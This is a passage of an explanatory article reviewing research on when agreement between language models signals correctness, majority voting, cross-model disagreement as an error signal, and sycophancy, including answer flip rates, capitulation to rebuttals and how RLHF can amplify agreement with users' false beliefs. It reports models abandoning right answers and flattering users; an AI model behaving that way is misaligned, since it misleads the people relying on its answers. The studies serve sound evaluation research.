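They then compared these distances with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. They measured shared failure between two models by taking the questions that at least one of them got wrong and calculating how often both gave the same wrong answer. In the 100-question example, this would be 9 out of 32, or 28%. To correct for chance, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models are to pick the wrong answers to each question.

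Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer failures. The corrected measure of shared failures fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failures, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares only orderings, was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks. Similarity of meaning alone barely predicted shared failures, so two chatbots that phrase the same thought differently may be a better pair to compare than two that seem to have different opinions.

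The effect is modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel of dissimilar models gives better answers. Even the least similar pairs shared more failures than the correction predicted. Part of that excess may come from hard questions, which can inflate this measure just as they inflate kappa.

### When a model agrees with itself

Getting the same answer after pressing "regenerate" is also a form of agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether such agreement indicates a correct answer, using 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Each participant ran assigned questions through two versions of the set-up, 50 times per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole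 numbers.

Ding compared self-consistency with whether the most common answer was correct. The rank correlations were positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA and had the weakest correlation. Each entry in the data is one participant's 50 samples for one question. In 77% of the full GPT-4.1's GPQA entries, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those entries.

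That figure means more beside the error rate for all entries:

| Model on GPQA Diamond | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong, all entries | Wrong, entries with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

High agreement lowered the chance of an error by only 4 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 12 to 14 points for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The reduction for GPT-4.1 mini is enough to help decide which answers to check, but agreement is still far from a guarantee that an answer is right.

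Some of the consistency had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across orders on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models avoided the letter D, whichever option it labelled. A user therefore learns more by asking again with the options reordered than by pressing "regenerate".

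Many confident errors also recurred across participants, who had written their own prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question. Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, so not all of these errors come from the model. The participants did not record model versions, but in Ding's own smaller run with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini and equally accurate.

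The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and are not trained to reason at length, so newer models are a useful check. Ding put 48 of the GPQA questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, ten times each. Opus was the most consistent, giving the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, but 36% of those consistent answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet. Opus was right on 58% of all the questions and Sonnet on 63%, a difference of two questions, which is too small to show that Sonnet is more accurate.

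The same check compared the Claude models' errors with GPT-4.1's. Haiku and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them. Pairing their wrong answers at random would have given about 5 matches. Sonnet matched GPT-4.1 on 10 of 14 shared errors, also well above chance, and Opus on 6 of 12, which chance could explain. Ding calls the check exploratory. Ding could not control the temperature, and the Claude models did some reasoning even when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

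### Majority votes

A user can also ask more than two models and take the most common answer. The classical argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as voters are added. For example, the majority of fifteen independent voters who are each right 75% of the time is correct about 98% of the time.

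Correlated errors make extra votes worth less. Averaging $N$ votes whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$ removes only as much random variation as averaging a smaller number of independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives that number as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6 independent votes. A and B's errors have a correlation of 0.46, so their two votes count as about 1.4. As $N$ grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of $1/\rho$, so a panel with a correlation of 0.46 cannot count as more than about 2.2 votes.

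Measurements of actual panels give results near that size. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families voted on test items, and the panel was worth an estimated 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models chose the better of two replies and were together worth 1.9 votes. Errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between different versions of Gemini (0.40). Adding five open-weight models, which anyone can download, raised the total to 3.8 votes because the two groups shared few errors. But the open-weight models were less accurate, and an independent vote from a poor judge can make the result worse.

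Forecasts correlate even more strongly. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which by the formula makes three models worth 1.2 votes. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. (Some correlation is unavoidable here, because a surprising event puts every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.)

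*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions about Colombian law, without web access and at temperature 0. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote missed a right answer that at least one model had given.

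Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors, and report that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave the weakest models, which were right on less than 60% of the questions, the same weight as Gemini, which must have lowered its accuracy. But weak models alone cannot explain the result, because the models' average accuracy was 75%, and equally accurate voters with independent errors would have reached about 98%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so for a user who didn't know which model was best, it would have been a better choice than picking one at random.

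Consulting more models could not have fixed some of the shared errors. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the prompt didn't include, and one depended on a 2024 court ruling that the researchers think was too recent to be in the models' training data. Models also tended to get questions wrong when the correct option was "both" or "none of the above".

Medical questions gave a similar result. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among 12 models scored 88.0% and the best single model scored 88.3%, a difference that chance could explain. The best possible committee had four members and scored 89.4% at about three times the cost of the single model, but the researchers could identify it only afterwards, using the answer key. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tried every group of three models from its pool and found that the majority vote beat the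 group's best member in only 10% of cases. That comparison favors the best member, because it was picked and tested on the same questions. With separate questions for picking and testing, the majority won in 19% of cases.

Voting over repeated samples from one model can make its answers worse. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 45%, a vote over many samples will almost never be right, while a single sample would be right 30% of the time. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting hurt accuracy on 57% of the GPQA Diamond questions for one small model and on 66% for another.

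### When a shared answer is good evidence

Voting works much better when wrong answers are spread over many options. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives the rule that if errors are spread evenly over $L$ wrong answers, any answer with more than $1/L$ of the votes must be correct, because no wrong answer can get that many. With three equally tempting wrong answers, a share above one third is enough. If there is only one tempting wrong answer, even a nearly unanimous vote can be wrong.

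The paper also estimated $L$ for questions on which the most common answer was wrong. The median was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which would put the threshold between 67% and 75%. For half of those questions, the threshold would be even higher. A user can't calculate $L$ without an answer key but can often guess whether it is large. If two models independently arrive at 48,317, they have probably both done the sum correctly, but two that both say "walk" may have made the same mistake.

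*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on reasoning problems, agreement across models can identify correct solutions better than process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. Its mathematical account assumes that a model that errs gives either a wrong answer that all the models are prone to or one of its own. The less often models give the shared wrong answer, the better consensus works. In this account, comparing answers cannot reduce the error rate below the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer.

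Agreement with the consensus can also rank models, even when the consensus is unreliable on single questions. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) had four models read the direction of symbols on eye charts, each in a fast and a thinking mode. How often a model agreed with the group's most common reading almost exactly matched its accuracy, for example 97.2% against 97.0% for GPT in fast mode. This match means little for one chart, on which every symbol pointed right. The models tended to answer "right" anyway, so agreement and accuracy would have matched there even if no model had read the chart.

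### Disagreement as an error signal

A model's own uncertainty is a poor warning when it is confidently wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, instead measure how surprising one model's answer is to a second model. The first model answers the question. The software then gives the question and the finished answer to the second model, which writes nothing. At each token of the answer, it computes the probability that it would have given to that token, considering everything before it. The probabilities are combined into a single number, the cross-model perplexity:

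$$\text{CMP}(x,\hat{y}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v\left(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ is the answer, $T$ is the answer's length in tokens and $p_v$ is the second model's probability. A high perplexity suggests a likely error. In the researchers' example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability. If that probability were 2% and the year were a single token, the perplexity would be 50. If the probability were 50%, the perplexity would be 2.

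The researchers judged the signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and rises to 1 for a perfect one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73, while the first model's own entropy, a measure of its uncertainty while writing, averaged 0.59. Perplexity's advantage was smaller on school mathematics problems (0.62 against 0.58), and entropy did better on trivia questions without a source text (0.78 against 0.75).

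These results come from small models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, and may not carry over to the leading ones. The method also needs the second model's token probabilities, which chat apps do not normally show. It needs only the text of the first model's answer, so a user could in principle check a ChatGPT answer with a model running on their own computer. But Gorbett and Jana did not test any pair in which the checker was weaker than the model it checked. When the two models were almost equally accurate, the signal could fail completely. With Mistral-7B answering trivia questions and Qwen2.5-7B checking, it scored 0.42, which is worse than chance. The method can also mark down a correct answer for unexpected wording.

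Anyone with two chat apps can use a simpler method by asking both models the same question and comparing the answers. Gorbett and Jana also tested this method, using pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than 5 points. The average AUROC scores were as follows.

| Signal | MMLU | Trivia, with source text | Trivia, without | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
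| Asking the second model whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparing the two models' answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Comparing ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Comparing two generated answers was at least as good as cross-model perplexity on every benchmark. Perplexity takes much less computing, because the checker reads an answer instead of writing one, and this may matter more to a company that screens every reply its product sends than to a person with one question. The 0.90 for school mathematics is partly due to how good some of the checkers were. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 90% of those problems, so its answers were nearly as good as an answer key for checking models that were right on 24% and 37%. In the 100-question example, where the models are closer in accuracy, disagreement with B has an AUROC of 0.70 as a sign that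 A is wrong.

Comparing answers is harder when they are long. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares their meanings using only the generated text. It measures how similar different models' replies are to each other and how similar one model's repeated replies are. The gap between the two counts as uncertainty, and it is large when a model keeps repeating a claim that the others don't make. Across ten tasks with long answers and five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, adding this gap to the usual measure of self-consistency made it easier to tell which answers to withhold. It helped most where a model gave the same wrong answer every time, so that asking it again was useless.

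## What does it show when a model gives way to another model's answer?

Models A and B disagree on 23 of the 100 questions in the running example, and comparing their answers can't show which model is right. If a user pastes A's answer into the conversation with B and B concedes, the strength of that evidence depends on how often B concedes when A is right and how often it concedes when A is wrong. If the two rates are equal, the concession provides no information about which model is right, however thoughtful it sounds. Many users would still treat it as settling the question.

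### Right answers against wrong arguments

*Who Flips?*, a study by researchers in Munich, measured something close to the second rate. In the first stage, a model receives a multiple-choice question and must defend one of the wrong options in exactly 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences. The instructions forbid expressing doubt, ban words such as "however" and require the model to argue against every other option. The model may refuse. In the second stage, a model answers the question normally in a fresh session. If its answer is right, the researchers show it the argument for the wrong option and ask again which answer is correct.

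The answer flip rate is the share of these right answers that the model then abandons:

$$\text{AFR} = P\left(\hat{a}_2 \neq a^{*} \mid \hat{a}_1 = a^{*}\right)$$

Here $a^{*}$ is the correct answer, $\hat{a}_1$ is the model's answer before it sees the argument and $\hat{a}_2$ is its answer afterwards.

The experiment tested seven models on 2,052 questions drawn evenly from MMLU's 57 subjects. The temperature was 0 and reasoning modes were off, but the prompt allowed a model to think in writing before answering. The flip rates, in per cent, were as follows.

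| Model | Own argument, no source given | Own argument, labelled as its own | Other models' arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 15.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 | 13.6 |

The first two columns average over all four argument lengths. The last column, the closest to a pasted answer, uses only ten-sentence arguments, again with no source given. At that length, the models gave way to their own arguments 50.2% of the time on average and to other models' arguments 48.6%, so other models' arguments were no more persuasive overall. GPT-5.1 gave way less often to other models' arguments (15.5%) than to its own (21.3%).

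Length itself made little difference. The average flip rate stayed between 47% and 50% whether the argument had one sentence or ten. The two smallest Qwen models flipped about 10 points more often with the longest arguments than with the shortest, while the three steadiest models flipped about 3 points less often, a drop that chance could explain. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session had a larger effect, 7.1 points on average and 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. (Other source labels work differently.)

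The model being challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and the model that wrote the argument explained 12.0%. Even so, the steadiest models wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments. Arguments by GPT-5.1, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-35B flipped at least 57% of the other models' right answers on average, while those by Llama-3.1-8B flipped only 24%. Part of that gap arises because each model's average leaves out its arguments against itself. Llama-3.1-8B was the easiest model to flip, so it raises every average except its own. If all seven models wrote equally persuasive arguments, the averages would still be about 54% for the top three and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B.

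For each question, the researchers also picked out the argument that had led the most models to change their answers. GPT-5.1 wrote 24% of these arguments, compared with the 14% expected if every model had written an equal share. So when someone compares chatbots, a strong model's mistakes may come with arguments that easily persuade a second model.

Flip rates also varied by subject, from an average of 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, and eight of the ten steadiest subjects were in science, technology or mathematics. The researchers suggest that a model can check a calculation, whereas a plausible counterargument is easier to construct where answers depend on interpretation. Models also shift readily when users argue with them about openly contested topics. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026)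 had a simulated user talk to 13 assistants about 38 topics, most of them matters of opinion. The assistants' positions followed the user's at a median rate of 50% when the user asked for their opinion and 79% when the user argued a side.

In *Who Flips?*, models were more likely to abandon a first answer that was long or full of hedges. More assertive arguments were not more likely to change a model's answer. Replies that gave way contained about six times as many phrases like "you are right" as replies that kept the original answer, and they were shorter, at about 1,150 characters compared with 1,800. A model's reluctance to argue for a falsehood did not predict whether it would keep its own answer. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 41% of the wrong arguments but then gave way to nearly all of them, while GPT-5.1 refused almost none.

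These rates don't transfer directly to a pasted answer. A's real reply may be less forceful, because it wasn't written under a ban on doubt. The study's prompt also ended by asking what the correct answer "then" was, "given this new reasoning", which rather suggests that the answer has changed. On the other hand, the rates could be too low, because the researchers challenged right answers to easy and hard questions alike, whereas two models mostly disagree on questions where at least one of them is unsure.

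That difference could be large. In the moral stories that Huang and Zhang used, a user's opposing opinion moved models about 40 points more on stories where a model's 21 repeated answers had split than on stories where all 21 had agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 92 points on its ten most evenly split stories and by 26 points overall, while Claude Opus 5 hardly moved on any story. The setting also matters. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models often defer to a rebuttal in conversation even when they can pick the right answer from two shown side by side.

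A more basic limit is that *Who Flips?* only tests what happens when a model with a right answer is given a wrong argument. A model that never changed its mind would score 0%, the best possible result, but would also never correct a mistake. *Who Flips?* acknowledges this and leaves the opposite case, in which a model with a wrong answer is given a sound argument, to other work.

### Counting corrections as well

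An earlier test, *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), put mathematical and medical questions to GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then disputed their answers and counted changes in both directions. The challenges came in four strengths, from a plain contradiction to one that added a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. The models changed from wrong to right in 43.5% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. *SycEval* calls the first kind of change progressive sycophancy and the second regressive sycophancy, and adds them for an overall sycophancy rate of 58.2%.

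The 14.7% isn't comparable with the flip rates in *Who Flips?*, because it is a share of all 15,345 responses, including those where the first answer was wrong and there was no right answer to abandon. Since 43.5% of the responses went from wrong to right, at least that many began with a wrong answer and at most 56.5% began with a right one. The models therefore abandoned at least 26% of their right answers (14.7 out of 56.5). By the same reasoning, they corrected at least 51% of their wrong ones. Both figures are minimums, so they don't show whether the models were more likely to change right answers or wrong ones.

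The paper on a later benchmark, *FIGS* (2026), criticises the overall rate for giving the same label to a model that wrongly yields to pressure without new evidence and one that rightly corrects a mistake after a valid challenge. *FIGS* scores the two separately, which comes closer to distinguishing capitulation from justified concession than the split into progressive and regressive changes does, because that split records only whether the answer improved.

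Tests on other models have given mixed results. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) challenged the answers of two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers, but when they had started with a wrong answer, they reached the right one in only 12.5% and 14% of cases. Some of that imbalance is to be expected when a question has several possible answers, because any switch from the right answer leads to a wrong one, while a switch from a wrong answer may lead to another wrong one.

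*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the reverse. A Claude Haiku model from 2024 changed up to 50% of its answers at a given follow-up if it had started out wrong, and about 10% if it had started out right. But the questions had ten options, so many of the changes from wrong answers may have been to other wrong answers. And even if each challenge changes only 10% of the remaining right answers, fewer than half are left after seven challenges. In one condition, Claude's accuracy fell from 77% to 30% by the seventh follow-up.

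The arithmetic problems in Huang and Zhang's study separate the two kinds of change most clearly. A model had to follow a small program that updates two counters over several rounds, and say whether one of them ended up past a given threshold. There are only two possible answers, so a model that drops a wrong answer always reaches the right one. When a user stated the opposite answer with some confidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 51 points. When the user only expressed mild doubt, the gap was 65 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, when the user stated the opposite answer.

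Sonnet usually redid the sum when challenged. It showed a calculation in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. When it recalculated, it ended with the right answer 85% to 94% of the time. When Haiku replied to a challenge without calculating, it switched its answer 98% of the time.

Both models ran with reasoning off, so we don't know what they would do with it on. A reasoning model works through a problem before it replies, so more models might behave like Sonnet. But recalculating helps only when the answer depends on a calculation, and on a question about history or law, B may have nothing to check the answer against except its memory.

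How far a model moves also depends on the kind of challenge. On the moral stories, the ranking of models by how far they moved when a user stated the opposite verdict was almost unrelated to their ranking when a user merely disputed theirs. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points under a stated opinion and 5 under mild doubt, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points under a stated opinion and 22 under mild doubt. A pasted answer contains a rival conclusion, so tests that use only "Are you sure?" are a poor guide to how a model will respond to it.

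### The value of a concession

In the 100-question example, A was right on 12 of the 23 disagreements and wrong on 11. Suppose, for illustration, that B concedes to 90% of A's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. On average, B then concedes on 10.8 of the 12 questions where A is right and 6.6 of the 11 where A is wrong. A is therefore right in 10.8 of the 17.4 concessions, or 62%, compared with 52% of all the disagreements.

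In terms of odds, a concession multiplies the odds that A is right by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{A right} \mid \text{B concedes})}{P(\text{A wrong} \mid \text{B concedes})} = \frac{12}{11} \times \frac{0.90}{0.60} \approx 1.64$$

The multiplier is 1.5 if B concedes. If B keeps its answer, the multiplier is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 0.25, and the chance that A is right drops to 21%. With these rates, the user learns much more from a refusal than from a concession, because this B concedes most of the time.

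B's refusal to concede doesn't prove that B is right. B was also wrong on 4 of the 11 questions that A got wrong. If B is as likely to concede on those 4 questions as on the other 7, it will be right in half of its refusals, and neither model will be right in 29% of them.

A user who always accepts B's final answer will be right on 13.6 of the 23 disagreements, compared with 12 for a user who always sides with A. Over all 100 questions, that is 81.6 right answers instead of 80. A user who always chose correctly between the two models' answers would get 87. The whole gain over siding with A comes from the cases where B refuses to give way, because when B concedes, both users end up with A's answer.

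Other assumed rates give very different results.

| B concedes when A is right | B concedes when A is wrong | Chance A is right after a concession | Chance A is right after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| 90% | 60% | 62% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 52% | 52% |
| 15% | 15% | 52% | 52% |
| 60% | 90% | 42% | 81% |

To judge a model's concessions, a user therefore needs to know both its answer flip rate and how often it accepts right answers when its own are wrong. GPT-5.1 gave up 15.5% of its right answers to other models' wrong arguments. If it also accepted 90% of right answers when its own were wrong, its concessions would be strong evidence that the other model was right, but if it accepted only 15.5%, they would be no evidence at all, because it would give way equally often to right and wrong answers. *Who Flips?* doesn't show which is the case.

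In the last row, B concedes more often to wrong answers than to right ones, so a concession is evidence against A's answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed this pattern on the arithmetic problems when a user stated the opposite answer.

B may also concede because its first answer was one it rarely gives. Huang and Zhang replaced the models' usual verdicts on the moral stories with ones the same models gave only occasionally. In nine of ten models, stating an opinion on the other side then made switching back 33 to 77 points more common than it was with no challenge. Other challenges had a similar effect, almost regardless of their wording. If B answers "drive" in nine runs out of ten but happened to say "walk" this time, its concession mostly reveals its own usual answer. The user could have learned that by asking B the question a few more times, without showing it A's reply.

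### Why training might teach models to give way

The usual explanation is that human raters reward agreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict which reply they will prefer, then trains the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

The best-known evidence that raters favour agreement is a 2023 analysis by Sharma and colleagues of human comparisons published by Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Training models to match the learned preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

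A preference among raters doesn't by itself show that training makes a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. In their idealised account, training turns the model's original probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ of giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$ into

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

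where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Replies with a high reward become more common and the others rarer. If agreeing replies have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones, agreement with the user's false belief increases. If they have a lower one, it decreases.

Suppose that raters prefer a reply that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 73% of the time. The standard method for learning rewards from comparisons sets the difference between two rewards equal to the log-odds that raters prefer the first reply, so the difference here is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If all agreeing replies share one reward and all correcting replies another, a model that agreed with a false belief in 20% of its replies before training will agree in 40% when $\beta$ is 1 and in 65% when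 $\beta$ is 2. A model that agreed in only 1% of its replies will rise to less than 3% when $\beta$ is 1. This kind of training can change the rate of agreement most where the model was undecided beforehand.

Training can reduce agreement even when raters usually prefer it, because the effect depends on the average of the log-odds. A few pairs in which agreement loses heavily can outweigh many in which it wins narrowly. For example, if agreeing replies win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, the average is slightly negative, and training will reduce agreement, at least when the training is weak.

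Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting replies scored higher on the rest. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on the first group of prompts and less common on the second, as the theory predicts. The reward models that the large companies use may behave differently.

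The effect of preference training can also be small. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training: pre-training on large amounts of text, instruction tuning on example replies, and preference training. One of the three tests was a version of SycEval in which GPT-5.5 wrote the user's rebuttals. In this test, the models changed from right to wrong answers at the following rates, in per cent:

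| Model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

All three models gave way most often before they had any training as assistants, and preference training raised the rate in only one of them. A model that has only been pre-trained just continues text, so its replies to a rebuttal are hard to interpret. On the other two tests, which measured flattering advice and agreement with a user's opinions, instruction tuning raised every model's scores, and preference training changed them much less. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training increased sycophancy in four, by 4.2 points on average.

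Yang and colleagues also searched for the source in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. The highest-scoring datasets all came from instruction tuning. They call this suggestive, because a dataset can trigger the pattern without having caused it.

The two studies are compatible. Shapira and colleagues show that preference training can make a model give way more or less, depending on the rewards, and Yang and colleagues found both increases and decreases. The newer results undermine the idea that human raters are the main cause. A model can learn to give way from ordinary text or from example replies before any rater compares its answers.

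None of this directly explains why a model gives way to another model. The theory concerns agreement with a belief that the user holds or implies, but the prompts in *Who Flips?* contained only an argument and expressed no such belief. Models may treat whatever a user pastes in as a hint of what the user thinks. The argument may also persuade them, in which case a model trained never to flatter could still abandon a right answer.

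## Do models give another model's answer the weight it deserves?

Adopting another model's answer can be the right response even if that answer turns out to be wrong, because a model can only use the information it has at the time. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much the other answer should change the model's confidence in its own.

### What Bayes' rule requires

Suppose a model is 75% sure of option b on a question with two options. It then learns that another model, which gets 70% of such questions right, chose a. If b is correct, the other model has made a mistake, which it does 30% of the time. If a is correct, the other model is right, as it is 70% of the time. The first model's confidence in b should therefore become

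$$P(b \mid \text{other model chose } a) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.30}{0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.225}{0.400} \approx 0.56$$

The model should keep answer b but with much less confidence. If the other model had also chosen b, the first model's confidence should have risen to 87.5%. In general, a model should switch only if the other model's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. A source that is right half the time on two-option questions should not change the model's confidence.

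The calculation assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. Suppose the first model is right on 75% of such questions and the other on 70%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 7.5% of the questions, and the first model is right in 56% of their disagreements. If they share errors and are both wrong on 15%, the other model alone is wrong on 15% and the first alone on 10%, so the first is right in 60% of their disagreements. Shared errors therefore make agreement less informative, but they also make the more accurate model more likely to be right when the two disagree. If the models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be right in a disagreement, however much their errors overlap.

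The 70% may also be too high for this question, because it is an average over a whole test, and questions that leave one model unsure tend to be hard for others too. If the other model is right on only 60% of such questions, the first model should stay 67% sure of b.

### Stubbornness and excessive doubt

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and University College London, compared models against this standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, by asking it to choose between two latitudes for a city, which it did correctly about 75% of the time. They measured its confidence from its token probabilities, which they flattened so that its confidence matched its actual accuracy.

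A second prompt then told Gemma that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen one of the options, and let Gemma change its answer. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either left Gemma's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". They tested each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions. Hiding the first answer let them compare Gemma's original confidence with its later choice when it had no record of its first answer, which would be impossible with people.

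Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Those averages include trials in which the adviser agreed or gave no answer. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%.

In a larger run with hidden answers, Kumaran and colleagues found how confident Gemma had to be before it kept its answer at least half the time against a contrary adviser:

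| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence needed under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The model in the worked example, 75% sure and facing a 70% adviser, would therefore have switched most of the time. Gemma often gave way even to an adviser whose answers the prompt described as no better than chance. (Some of these changes were random, since the averages imply that up to 12.5% of hidden answers changed without any advice.)

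Across all levels of accuracy, advice that disagreed with Gemma's first answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have when that answer was hidden. Advice that agreed moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should have, so Gemma was not simply too trusting of other models.

When Gemma received no advice, seeing its own first answer made it about 21 points more confident in that answer, although it had no new information. After allowing for that increase, contrary advice still changed its confidence about twice as much as it should have.

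Stubbornness and excessive doubt can therefore occur in the same reply and partly cancel out. For example, under Bayes' rule, the model that is 75% sure should lose 19 points of confidence, ending at 56%. With these averages, if its first answer is hidden, it would lose about 48 points, ending at 27%, and switch answers. If the answer is visible, it would lose about 38 points but also gain 21, ending near 58%. That is almost correct, but only because the two errors offset each other. Removing only one error, for example by hiding the model's earlier answer, could make its judgement worse.

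Gemma was not just copying the visible answer, since it changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers replaced its correct answers to an easy question about even numbers with wrong ones. The boost also persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt. It disappeared when the prompt credited the visible answer to another language model. Gemma then changed visible answers about as often (33.2%) as hidden ones (31.3%). Models may thus give extra weight to whatever a prompt presents as their own, which would fit the finding in *Who Flips?* that models gave way more often to counterarguments labelled as their own.

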